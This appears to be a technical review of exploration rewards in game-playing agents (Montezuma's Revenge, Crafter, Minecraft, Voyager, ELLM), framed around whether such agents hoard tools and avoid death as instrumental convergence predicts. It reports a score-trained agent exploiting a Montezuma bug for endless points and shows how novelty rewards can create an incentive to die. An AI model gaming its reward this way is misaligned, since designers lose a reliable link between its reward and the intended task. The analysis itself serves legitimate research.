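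Discounting is probably part of the reason. Rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart even with the best possible play. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61% with 0.999. If an agent with one key stands at a door and the only other door it could open is 500 steps away, saving the key gives a higher discounted return only if the far door leads to more than about 150 times as much reward as the near one with a factor of 0.99, or about 1.65 times as much with 0.999.

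The standard agent in Burda and colleagues' experiments used a discount factor of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the exploration reward. New rooms at the end of the level therefore counted for almost nothing when the agent was deciding whether to open an early door. Points at the end of the level still counted, but they gave the agent little reason to wait, because the researchers capped each game reward at 1 during training. A key worth 100 points and a door worth 300 both counted as 1, so a late door was worth no more than an early one, apart from whatever lay behind it.

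A longer horizon for the exploration reward did not solve the problem. When Burda and colleagues raised its discount factor to 0.999 in agents that also received the score, performance got worse. They note that this conflicts with their result for reward-free agents, where the same change was associated with visiting more rooms.

Discounting also matters little until the agent has gone through the last doors, and to reach them it must first save two keys by accident. If it opens an easy door 95% of the time when it has a key, it will walk past two such doors in a row about once in 400 tries (0.05² = 0.0025). It must then survive the rest of the level, and training must connect the reward at the end with the two doors the agent left shut much earlier.

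This makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about hoarding. It does suggest that the agent was not strongly drawn to holding keys for their own sake. The RND reward gave it a slight reason to hold them, since the screen shows the player's keys, but this did not outweigh the reward for opening a door. However, this agent also earned points for each door, unlike a reward-free agent. Burda and colleagues give no figures for how many keys their reward-free agents kept.

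The failure also does not show that a more capable exploring agent would spend its keys as quickly. An agent that could plan across the whole level would save two keys to see the last room, for the same reason that another agent spends them early to see a nearby one. Saving keys for the last doors would therefore not be hoarding. A clearer sign of hoarding would be an agent that keeps collecting and holding keys when it has no door left to open.

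Keys are also less scarce than the count of four suggests. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the key in the first room reappears after a delay, and describes a bug that turns this into an endless supply of points. If the player touches the platform with the rolling skull in the level's middle room while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points without opening a door. An agent trained on the score can repeat this indefinitely, losing each key it collects and exploring no further. The researchers added a check that detects the bug and restarts the search from a valid state.

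## Collecting and crafting in Crafter

An agent in Crafter can walk across grassland for a whole episode without collecting anything, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it must take a key to leave the first room. An agent that collects wood in Crafter therefore does so without needing it to keep exploring. Crafter also logs each kind of item separately, so researchers can follow an agent's progress from its first piece of wood towards a diamond, while most Atari studies count only points and rooms.

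### The 2021 baselines

Hafner trained RND and Plan2Explore in Crafter without the task reward and compared them with an agent that acts at random. Each run lasted one million steps, with 10 random seeds per method. Hafner used RND's default Atari settings, built Plan2Explore on DreamerV2, and kept DreamerV2's settings.

The table gives the percentage of all training episodes in which each agent unlocked an achievement. The last column is for DreamerV2 trained on the task reward.

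| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% |
| Collect drink | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% |
| Collect sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 86.6% |
| Place plant | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% | 84.4% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 92.7% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 59.6% |
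| Make wood sword | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 40.2% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 42.7% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.7% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Make stone sword | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Crafter score** | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 10.0% |

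Both exploring agents collected wood in about twice as many episodes as the random agent, placed a table in nearly four times as many, and made a wood pickaxe in roughly ten times as many. Their relative lead grew along the technology tree, but the success rates fell to almost zero.

An agent needs wood to place a table and a table to make a pickaxe, so dividing each step's rate by the rate for the step before gives the chance of continuing. The random agent placed a table in 18% of the episodes in which it collected wood, while RND and Plan2Explore did so in about 34%. The random agent made a pickaxe in about 7% of the episodes in which it placed a table, RND in 15% and Plan2Explore in 20%.

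An agent could produce these figures without having learned what a pickaxe is for. If it gathers wood because each piece changes the inventory, it will have more wood the next time it tries the table or pickaxe action, even if it chooses those actions at random. To learn what a pickaxe makes possible, it has to mine something, and the exploring agents almost never did. If episodes lasted 200 steps, for example, a run would contain 5,000 episodes, and RND would collect stone in about 30 of them, which is very little experience from which to learn that pickaxes are worth making.

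Hafner writes that the exploring agents occasionally make stone swords, although the table gives a rate of 0.0%. Both can be right, because any rate below 0.05%, or one episode in 2,000, rounds to 0.0%. At such a low rate, the agents could easily have made the swords by accident.

### Where the random agent did better

RND and Plan2Explore completed some achievements less often than the random agent. The random agent collected a sapling in half of its episodes, RND in about a third and Plan2Explore in about a quarter. The drop was even steeper for planting a sapling and for waking up after sleeping.

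Adding up all 22 success rates gives the average number of different achievements per episode. The random agent has the highest total at 2.28, followed by Plan2Explore at 2.08 and RND at 1.90. The Crafter score ranks the random agent last because it gives extra weight to rare achievements. Leaving out the Wake Up achievement also puts the random agent last on the total, with 1.34 against 1.60 for Plan2Explore and 1.82 for RND.

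The exploring agents may have slept less because a sleeping player encounters little that is new. The drop in saplings matters more here because saplings are a resource, and a planted one grows into food that the player can harvest hundreds of steps later. Saplings may have dropped because they lost their novelty. Even random actions often produce one, so they probably became familiar early in training.

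Episode length may also have affected these results, because an agent that dies early has less time to find a sapling. Hafner fixed the number of steps in a run but not the number of episodes. All three agents without a task reward ate a plant in 0.0% of episodes, so they had almost no chance to learn what planting leads to.

The exploring agents were also less likely than the random agent to plant a sapling once they had one. The random agent planted one in 89% of the episodes in which it collected one, RND in 63% and Plan2Explore in 55%. The lower rates could reflect hoarding or just less frequent use of the planting action. They do not measure how many saplings an agent carried or for how long.

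RND also did poorly at the end of training, with an average return of 0.7 over the last 100,000 steps, compared with 2.1 for both Plan2Explore and the random agent. These returns count task points, which RND never received as reward. The spread around each figure was more than one point, so the gap is uncertain. A late decline would be consistent with RND's reward fading over time.

### What the task reward adds

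DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore share a world model and most of their settings, so they differ mainly in their reward. DreamerV2 made a wood pickaxe in 59.6% of episodes and Plan2Explore in 3.3%. DreamerV2 collected stone in 42.7% of episodes and Plan2Explore in 0.5%. The shared learner can therefore make tools far more often within one million steps than it does under Plan2Explore's objective.

Crafter's task reward is much like an exploration bonus, because repeating an achievement within an episode earns nothing. Apart from the small rewards for health, it is an episodic novelty bonus based on 22 events that Hafner chose. DreamerV2 therefore received a bonus almost only for useful milestones, and that bonus did not fade during training. Plan2Explore received a reward for any situation in which its five networks made different predictions, and most such situations have nothing to do with tools.

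Agents trained on the task reward can also fail to make tools. Rainbow, a standard agent without a world model, trained on that reward and made a wood pickaxe in 4.8% of episodes. It collected stone in only 0.2%, less often than either exploring agent.

### C-TeC and unpredictable futures

Mohamed and colleagues gave agents without a task reward a thousand times as much training, one billion steps, in Craftax-Classic. Their own agent, C-TeC, receives a reward when its future is hard to predict.

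The method starts from stored play. It draws a state s, the action a that the agent took there, and a state s_f from later in the same episode. One network turns s and a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns s_f into a list of the same length, ψ(s_f). Training moves the two lists closer together if s_f really did follow s and a, and pushes them apart if s_f came from a different part of the stored play. This is called contrastive learning. Afterwards, a small distance means that s_f is much more likely after s and a than it is in general. The intrinsic reward is the distance itself:

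r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖.

The agent then trains its policy on this reward, adds the new experience to the store and repeats. Random noise that is equally likely everywhere does not help distinguish one future from another, so it should not attract the agent. In a grid world with a noisy TV, C-TeC still visited every cell.

If the networks were perfect, the average reward would be

−Σ p(s_f | s, a) log [ p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f) ],

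where p(s_f | s, a) is the probability of the later state after s and a, and p(s_f) is its share of later states in the stored play as a whole. Suppose that the stored play is split equally among four states, and take logarithms to base 2. An action that makes all four equally likely has a reward of 0, the maximum. An action that leaves two equally likely has a reward of −1, and one with a certain outcome has a reward of −2. If a state makes up only 1% of the stored play, an action that is certain to lead there has a reward of about −6.6.

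This formula would discourage an agent from making its first tools. Collecting a first stone leads predictably to a state that is rare in the stored play, so perfect networks would give it a very low reward. Mohamed and colleagues also explain that the formula favours states the agent has visited but cannot easily reach from its current position over states it has never visited.

The incentive to find new items probably comes from the networks' errors instead. The reward is higher where the networks have not yet learned the features they need to match states with their futures, which is likely with an unfamiliar item. C-TeC resembles prediction-error curiosity in this way. Mohamed and colleagues found that exploration got worse when they replaced the two networks with a single one that takes s, a and s_f together, which suggests that the details of the learned model matter as much as the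 formula.

C-TeC unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than RND, prediction-error curiosity, E3B and a random agent. Mohamed and colleagues plot the sum of the success rates over training and show pictures of some achievements from one evaluation episode, but they don't give success rates for each achievement. In Hafner's results, the random agent had the highest total of this kind because it slept so often. C-TeC's higher total could therefore come from stone and iron tools, or from more drinking, planting and sleeping, so it is weak evidence of tool-making, though good evidence of broader behaviour.

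C-TeC's lead may be partly due to its larger networks. In Craftax-Classic, its two networks each had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, while those for RND and prediction-error curiosity had two layers of 256. All the agents received the inventory and the surrounding terrain as a list of 1,345 numbers, so picking up an item changed their input directly and they did not have to learn to recognize it from pixels.

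### Looking forward or looking back

Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD, an agent introduced by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*. ETD receives a reward for reaching states that are hard to get to from anywhere it has already been in the episode. It measures the distance from a state x to a state y as

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ],

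where p(y | x) is the probability that the agent, having started from x, is in y at a randomly chosen later moment, with earlier moments more likely to be chosen. If this probability is 20% when the agent starts from y itself and 1% when it starts from x, the distance is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If it is 10% from x, the distance is only about 0.7.

The reward is the shortest distance from any earlier state in the episode to the current state, so returning to an earlier state earns nothing. Because the earlier states include the previous one, a step can earn a large reward only if the agent rarely makes it.

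In Crafter, Jiang and colleagues gave their agents the task reward as well as this bonus. Mohamed and colleagues removed the task reward and rebuilt C-TeC on ETD's code to make the comparison fairer. C-TeC did much better than ETD in Crafter. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because C-TeC uses possible future states rather than past ones, as ETD does, and so may better capture a state's long-term value for exploration.

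If this is right, C-TeC would be a good candidate for an agent that gains options, since pickaxes could stay valuable to it after they are no longer novel.

Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the difference between C-TeC and ETD with two small worlds. In one, the agent moves down a branching tree. Its first move nearly always succeeds, but at the next fork its attempts to go further usually fail. C-TeC learns to stay at that second fork, where several futures are still possible, while ETD heads for the deepest point and tries to stay there. In the other world, the agent chooses between two branches of the same shape. It moves quickly down one, but on the other it has a 90% chance of getting stuck at each step. C-TeC chooses the fast branch, and ETD chooses the slow one.

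In these examples, C-TeC does not seem to build up its options. In the tree, it keeps its options open by not taking any of them. An agent that did the same in Crafter might make a pickaxe and never mine anything. On the fast branch, it soon reaches the end and has to stay there for most of the 30-step episode. The formula can still give a high reward for this. If the final state makes up 90% of the later states in the stored play, staying there has a reward of log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.15, close to the maximum of 0. Mohamed and colleagues say they do not see agents collapse into a single state in practice. Even so, the reward depends on how closely an action's possible outcomes match the agent's usual experience, not on how many outcomes are possible.

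C-TeC also used a short horizon in Craftax-Classic. The discount factor for choosing later states was 0.3, so the first three states in the sequence had about 97% of the weight, and a pickaxe usually becomes useful later than that. The policy had a separate discount factor of 0.99, so training could still connect a pickaxe with rewards many steps away, but that would be true with any other intrinsic reward. The comparison with ETD was in Crafter, so the Craftax-Classic setting bears only indirectly on the conjecture.

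Several simpler differences could each explain more of C-TeC's lead over ETD than whether the reward depends on future or past states. Mohamed and colleagues tried several configurations of C-TeC and kept the one with the best overall performance, but ran ETD with its published settings, which Jiang and colleagues had tuned for agents with a task reward. ETD also needs a special type of network to measure distances, and it compares each state only with others from the same episode, whereas C-TeC compares possible futures with stored play from many episodes.

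Results with simulated robots are also evidence against a general advantage for looking forward. C-TeC explored more than ETD with a humanoid body and about as much with a four-legged one, but ETD did better with a robot arm that could move a cube. The arm is the most similar to Crafter in that the agent must handle an object. A better test would use the same networks and the same amount of tuning for both rewards, and count the tools each agent makes.

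### Rewarding rare changes

Parisi and colleagues designed a reward that more directly favours interaction with objects. Their method, change-based exploration transfer (CBET), gives the agent

r = 1 / (n(s) + n(c)),

where n(s) is the number of visits to the state and n(c) is the number of times the agent has seen the same change from one state to the next. Suppose the agent takes a step that brings it to a new state, but has seen the same kind of change 999 times. With n(s) = 1 and n(c) = 999, it receives 0.001. If both the state and the change are new, it receives 0.5. This should make mining and building more attractive than walking. However, it does not distinguish useful changes from useless ones, so a first pebble can earn as much as a first pickaxe.

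Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added this reward to the task reward of DreamerV3. It modestly raised the average return over five runs of one million steps in Crafter. The gain seemed to shrink when they gave DreamerV3 more simulated practice per step, and it largely disappeared at the highest setting. They ran each of these settings only once and had to stop some runs early, so they draw no firm conclusion.

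In Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the same bonus lowered DreamerV3's average return and made its results much more variable. The task was to find a key and unlock a door, the kind of interaction that a reward for rare changes should encourage. The bonus did help IMPALA, an agent without a world model, so its effect depends on the learner as well as the game.

Ferrao and Cunha also trained agents for a million steps with CBET as their only reward. They then froze each agent's policy and combined it with a second policy that trained on the task reward. In Minigrid, the agents first explored a world with a key and a locked door, but DreamerV3 scored almost nothing for the first 200,000 steps of the unlocking task. If it had learned to fetch keys and open doors reliably while exploring, its early scores should have been higher. However, the second policy was untrained at first and may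 have interfered with whatever the first had learned.

In Crafter, DreamerV3 did better than IMPALA throughout the second phase. Both had gone through the exploration phase, so the comparison does not show whether exploration helped. Ferrao and Cunha ran each agent only once. They measured only returns, so their results do not show what the agents collected while they had no task reward.

### Current agents with a task reward

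Adding an exploration reward also made little difference in the full version of Craftax, a larger game that combines Crafter with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this game for one billion steps with five seeds. A standard agent reached 9.31% of the maximum reward, and 9.62% with an RND exploration bonus. It reached 11.66% with a different bonus that encourages the agent to vary its actions, and 11.68% with both. All of these agents received the task reward throughout, so the results don't show what RND would achieve alone.

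Agents with a task reward have improved a great deal in Crafter since DreamerV2. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues report 69.66% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after one million steps in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3. The maximum is 22 points, so these results equal about 15.3 and 11.7 points per episode. In Hafner's tests of the original Crafter, DreamerV2 averaged 9.0 points, Plan2Explore 2.1 and expert human players 14.3.

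An agent that averages 15.3 points must mine regularly, because only 12 of the 22 achievements can be unlocked without collecting stone or coal. One million steps are therefore enough to learn regular mining with the task reward, whereas the reward-free agents of 2021 collected stone in fewer than one episode in 100. Some of this gap comes from better learning methods rather than the reward. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a current agent for a million steps on an intrinsic reward alone and report how often it unlocks each achievement.

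## Minecraft, and agents that borrow a language model's knowledge

Crafter copies Minecraft's technology tree in a small, flat world. There is little evidence on reward-free agents in Minecraft itself. Three groups trained such agents between 2017 and 2021 and reported some wood collecting, some walking and some use of a ready-made pickaxe, but no crafted tools. Agents that get far up the tree usually have either a task reward, as DreamerV3 did, or a language model, which contains a good deal of information about Minecraft from the huge amounts of human text it was trained on.

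### What reward-free agents have done

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tested agents in MineRL Treechop, a version of Minecraft that awards points for breaking and collecting wood. An RND agent trained without these points earned 0.0013 per step, or about one point every 770 steps, while an agent that acted at random earned 0.0012 per step.

Agents trained on the points did no better than agents that explored without them. One that received only the points earned 0.0012 per step, and one that received both the points and the RND reward earned 0.0011. Minecraft runs slowly, so each agent had only 12 million frames of play, and Matusch and colleagues blame the low scores on this. If agents cannot learn to chop wood in that time even when they get points for it, the experiment is weak evidence about whether novelty would eventually lead them to do it.

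Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft*, describe intrinsically motivated agents as aiming to gain resources and influence. Their own agents learned only to walk to particular places. The method starts with recordings of random play, which a network sorts into ten groups of similar observations. The agent then gets a group number at the start of each episode and a reward of 1 for every step on which its observation belongs to that group. This raises the mutual information between the group number Z and the state S,

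I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the state is known. With ten equally likely groups, the maximum is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which the agent reaches if its state always gives away which group it is heading for.

Such an agent has no reason to gather wood unless one of the groups depends on it, and no group can represent anything that didn't occur in random play. Nieto and colleagues used random play because they considered covering complex 3D worlds evenly to be an unsolved problem.

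*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest example of tool use. Its small Minecraft arena contains a pickaxe, a shovel, five diamond blocks and a cart on rails. The blocks stand between the agent and the cart, and the agent can break them with the pickaxe. The shovel has no use. Each episode lasts 40 steps, or ten seconds.

The agent sets its own goals by picking an object and a random place to move it to. It then looks up the past behaviour that came closest to achieving the goal, changes that behaviour slightly and tries it. It mostly picks objects that it is getting better at moving, so its intrinsic reward is for growing control rather than for novelty itself. The table shows median results at the end of training. For the pickaxe and the shovel, the result is the share of the arena's cells to which the agent moved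 the object. For the blocks, it is the share of the 32 possible combinations of broken and intact blocks that the agent produced, and for the cart, it is the number of different outcomes.

| How the agent chose goals | Pickaxe | Shovel | Blocks | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals, random behaviour | 6% | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| Cart goals only | 7% | 6% | 3% | 0 |
| One goal for all objects at once | 15% | 11% | 11% | 0 |
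| A random object each time | 35% | 27% | 77% | 162 |
| Objects it was getting better at moving | 45% | 34% | 84% | 360 |
| An order designed by the researchers | 51% | 37% | 100% | 787 |

A figure of 3% for the blocks is one combination out of 32, so the typical agent broke none. Agents that pursued only the cart never moved it, whereas agents that also set goals for the other objects usually did. Random behaviour reached the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes, compared with about 10% when the agent practised moving around. Practising with the pickaxe then broke a block about 1% of the time, and practising with blocks led to the cart about 8% of the time.

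So a self-computed reward can lead an agent through a chain of prerequisites in Minecraft. But the agents also carried the useless shovel to a third of the arena, nearly as much of it as they reached with the pickaxe. Forestier and colleagues had given each object its own set of goals, so the agents had a reason to move either tool, useful or not. Agents whose goals covered all the objects at once did far worse with both tools and almost never reached the cart. These agents also lacked a rule that protects the successful first part of a behaviour from random changes, so the goals may not explain the whole difference. No agent had to make a pickaxe, because one was already there to pick up.

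### Why Minecraft is harder than Crafter

Crafter's technology tree is up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Minecraft's is deeper because it has extra crafting steps. To make a wooden axe, for example, the player must first make three planks and two sticks.

Agents in Minecraft also get fewer steps in which to explore. C-TeC's agent took a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, about 80 times as many as each of Matusch and colleagues' agents took in Minecraft. That many steps was practical because Craftax-Classic runs about 250 times as fast as the original Crafter.

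The 3D view also makes novelty harder to define, because turning the camera changes the picture. In Treechop, the random agent had more varied observations than the reward-free RND agent, with an entropy of 16.2 against 14.8, and Matusch and colleagues suspect that random camera movement is the reason. Different places can also look the same. On a realistic map, Nieto and colleagues' agents could not tell two similar mountains apart from the picture alone, and one of their ten groups spread over most of the map. Adding the player's coordinates made at least six of the ten skills usable.

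Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) address the long chains in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. Their method divides recordings of play into skills and identifies how small skills combine into larger ones. It needs no rewards or action labels, and they tested it in Craftax and the full version of Minecraft. Because the method analyses recordings and does not choose actions in the game, the results don't show what an exploring agent would collect.

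### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, avoided most of these difficulties by having GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play the game by writing programs. Nothing in the system trains on a reward, and GPT-4 itself does not change during play. Voyager works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the player's situation, including the inventory, nearby blocks and the tasks completed or failed so far, and proposes the next task.
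2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from earlier tasks as examples.
3. The program runs in Minecraft. Any error messages go back to GPT-4, which revises the program.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into a library of skills. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

Voyager's overall goal is to discover as many different things as possible, which Wang and colleagues compare to novelty search. The earlier *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) also adapted the order of Minecraft goals to the agent's progress, but Wang and colleagues say it was limited to a curated list of items. In Voyager, GPT-4 generates the goals during play.

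Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. The next table shows the average number of rounds each system needed to make its first tool of each kind, and how many of its three runs succeeded. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that also used GPT-4.

| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
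|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Two other language-model agents, ReAct and Reflexion, made no tools, so a language model's knowledge is not enough without a good way to apply it.

This is far beyond anything the reward-free agents did, but it is weak evidence that seeking variety leads to tools. A novelty-seeking agent has to discover by playing that a pickaxe lets it mine stone and iron, whereas GPT-4 had learned this from human text before its first move. Some of its mistakes reflect ideas it could not have picked up from playing. It sometimes told the player to craft a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

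GPT-4's prompt also states outright that the player should "look for rare resources, upgrade my equipment and tools using better materials". It gives "mine", "craft" and "smelt" as example tasks, and rules out building, planting and trading. For the first few tasks, the inventory description lists only a few items, such as logs, planks, sticks, coal and pickaxes, nearly all of which belong to the technology tree. An agent with these instructions would gather materials and make tools even if variety did not tend to require them.

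Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposed tasks with a random curriculum, and the number of items Voyager obtained fell by 93%, from 63 to about 4. They explain that some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. Voyager still had its programs, error messages and skill library, so most of its progress depended on choosing suitable tasks in a sensible order.

A second test shows that Voyager had to learn little of this by exploring. It started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. With the skills from its earlier exploration, it obtained each item in all three attempts. Without those skills, it still obtained the diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts and the other items every time, but it took longer, averaging 30 rounds for the golden sword instead of 18.

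Voyager also has a much easier interface than the agents of Matusch and colleagues. It can mine a block or craft an item with one line of code, it reads the names of nearby blocks instead of looking at a picture, and it gets a message listing the missing ingredients when an attempt fails. A fairer test of novelty-seeking would keep this interface and replace GPT-4's choice of tasks with a simple bonus for items the agent has never held.

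### A language-model agent without orders to collect

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction to gather things. They connected an AI coding assistant to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, but gave it no task. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on the island. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their written notes.

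Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded a combination of jumping and moving that let them climb, and eight reached the highest point. When Cloos and colleagues later set tasks such as building a tall tower, these agents generally did better than agents new to the environment. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique made the agent worse at the task that needed that technique.

They showed less interest in stockpiling. One agent discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes, and recorded this as an unlimited supply. It used some of the extra cubes to spell its name, but spent the second half of its run arranging the original twelve in patterns. It had little reason to stockpile, since the island's hourly reset would have wiped out any stock and there was no technology tree. The underlying model had also learned from human text what curious people do, so the agent's behaviour,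 like Voyager's, is not evidence of what a reward for coverage alone would produce.

### Rewards for goals that a language model suggests

ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) allows a more direct comparison, because it uses a language model only to set the rewards for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tested it in a modified version of Crafter. At each step, the language model Codex receives a description of what the player sees and carries, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". Another network compares each goal with a description of what the agent just did. If Δ is the highest similarity to any of the goals, the reward is

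r = Δ if Δ > T, and 0 otherwise,

where T is a fixed threshold. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents trained with RND or APT unlocked fewer than three. Du and colleagues also trained two agents that could earn a reward for each goal once per episode. One, the "oracle", received rewards only for sensible goals, while the other received them for any goal that the game's commands could express, including absurd ones such as drinking a tree. The oracle reached about nine achievements and the other fewer than three. Both rewards favour novelty in the same way, so the gap comes from rewarding only the new things that are worth doing.

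A language model's knowledge is especially valuable in the modified version of Crafter. Du and colleagues replaced the game's all-purpose action with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Most of the new actions are useless, so an agent without common sense can waste far more time than in the original game.

Some of the knowledge also came from the researchers. Their prompt included two worked examples, which contained six of the ten sensible goals that ELLM agents were rewarded for. In a preliminary test with only two example goals and more general instructions, the agents did about as well, so the examples probably don't explain the whole advantage.

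*Motif* (2023) found a similar advantage in the dungeon game NetHack. Its reward comes from a language model's preferences between game situations. Agents trained on this reward alone scored more points than agents trained directly on the game score. They also made progress on several harder tasks where agents with an RND bonus had no success. The language model preferred situations that were likely to lead to discoveries and progress, so these agents also started with human ideas about what matters in a game.

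ELLM's reward does little to encourage stockpiling, because agents earn nothing for chopping a second tree in the same episode. Du and colleagues later tested the agents on chopping four trees in a row because the agents were unlikely to have learned this while exploring.

Codex's suggested goals also did not reliably lead agents to make tools. They never included making a wood pickaxe, so ELLM agents received no reward for making the one item that unlocks the rest of the technology tree. They sometimes included mining stone when the player had no pickaxe, but the agent could earn that reward without one, just by trying to mine while facing a stone.

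## Why exploring agents avoid death, and when they do not

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will stay alive as well as gather tools, because a dead player can do nothing more. But most video games restart after the player dies, and the agent explores again from the beginning. An agent that dies therefore loses only the difference between the rewards it would have received had it survived and the rewards it gets after the restart. Whether training counts those later rewards depends on how researchers define the return.

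### The reward hidden in "game over"

Reinforcement-learning software usually signals the end of each game, and the return counts no reward after that point. When the player dies, the value update r + γV(s′) drops its second term, as if no further reward could come.

An end-of-episode signal alone can teach an agent to survive. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, living indefinitely is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 and death is worth 0, so training makes the agent avoid death, although the reward has nothing to do with exploring. With a reward of −1 per step, training would make it die as fast as possible. Count bonuses and squared prediction errors are never negative, so combining them with an end-of-episode signal also rewards the agent for staying alive.

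*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. If a curious agent did well at Breakout, researchers could not tell whether curiosity or the end-of-episode signal was responsible.

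They therefore removed the end-of-game signal and trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the reward and no score. When the player died, the next state s′ was the opening of the next game, and the return kept counting rewards from there. The agent had reason to avoid death only if it led to states the agent could already predict, which earned little reward.

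The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out, so the agent has more to predict. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, so the agent has to keep the ball in play to keep seeing unfamiliar patterns.

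Breakout is good evidence for this explanation because a high score requires staying alive. Scores are weaker evidence of survival in games that award points for other things. The curious agent with action-related features, like those of Pathak and colleagues, outscored a random agent in about 75% of the Atari games, and in some games a curious agent did worse than random.

In Burda and colleagues' RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained without the score as a reward found more rooms and earned more points when their return continued past "game over" than when it stopped there. The researchers explain this with an imaginary player, Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her return stops at "game over", failure counts as losing everything she could have discovered later, when she would really only have to replay the beginning.

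Suppose an agent can get a return of 10 by playing safely, or try a risky manoeuvre that has a 20% chance of earning 40 and otherwise kills it. If the return stops at death, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the agent should play safely. If the return continues after death and starting again is worth 9, the attempt is worth 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2, so the agent should try it. The end-of-episode signal, which stops the return at death, can therefore make an agent survive longer and explore less.

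The BYOL-Explore agent's return stopped at "game over", so some of its success without the game score may have come from an implicit reward for staying alive.

### What a death costs

Once the return continues past death, we can calculate the cost of dying. Suppose that an agent has reached a part of the game where each step gives an intrinsic reward of 1. If it dies, it needs 50 steps to get back, and each of those familiar steps gives only 0.1. After that, it receives the same rewards as if it had lived. With γ = 0.99, the death costs

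(1.0 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 35.5.

The agent's return would be 100 if it stayed alive, so dying reduces it by about a third. With an end-of-episode signal, the agent would lose all 100. The proportional loss is smaller with a longer horizon. At γ = 0.999, the same 50 steps reduce the return by about 44 out of 1,000, or 4%.

With the rewards reversed, an agent that has exhausted its surroundings gets 0.1 per step, while a new life would give it 1 per step for 50 steps before the reward fell to 0.1 again. Dying now gains the agent about 35.5 in discounted reward. An end-of-episode signal would hide this incentive, because the agent would then value staying alive at 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 and death at 0.

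The way an agent counts novelty can give it an incentive to die. If it resets its counts at the start of every episode and its return includes rewards from after death, each death makes the whole world count as new again. Ferrao and Cunha point out that resetting the counts at random, as Parisi and colleagues do, stops the first states of an episode from always giving higher rewards than later ones.

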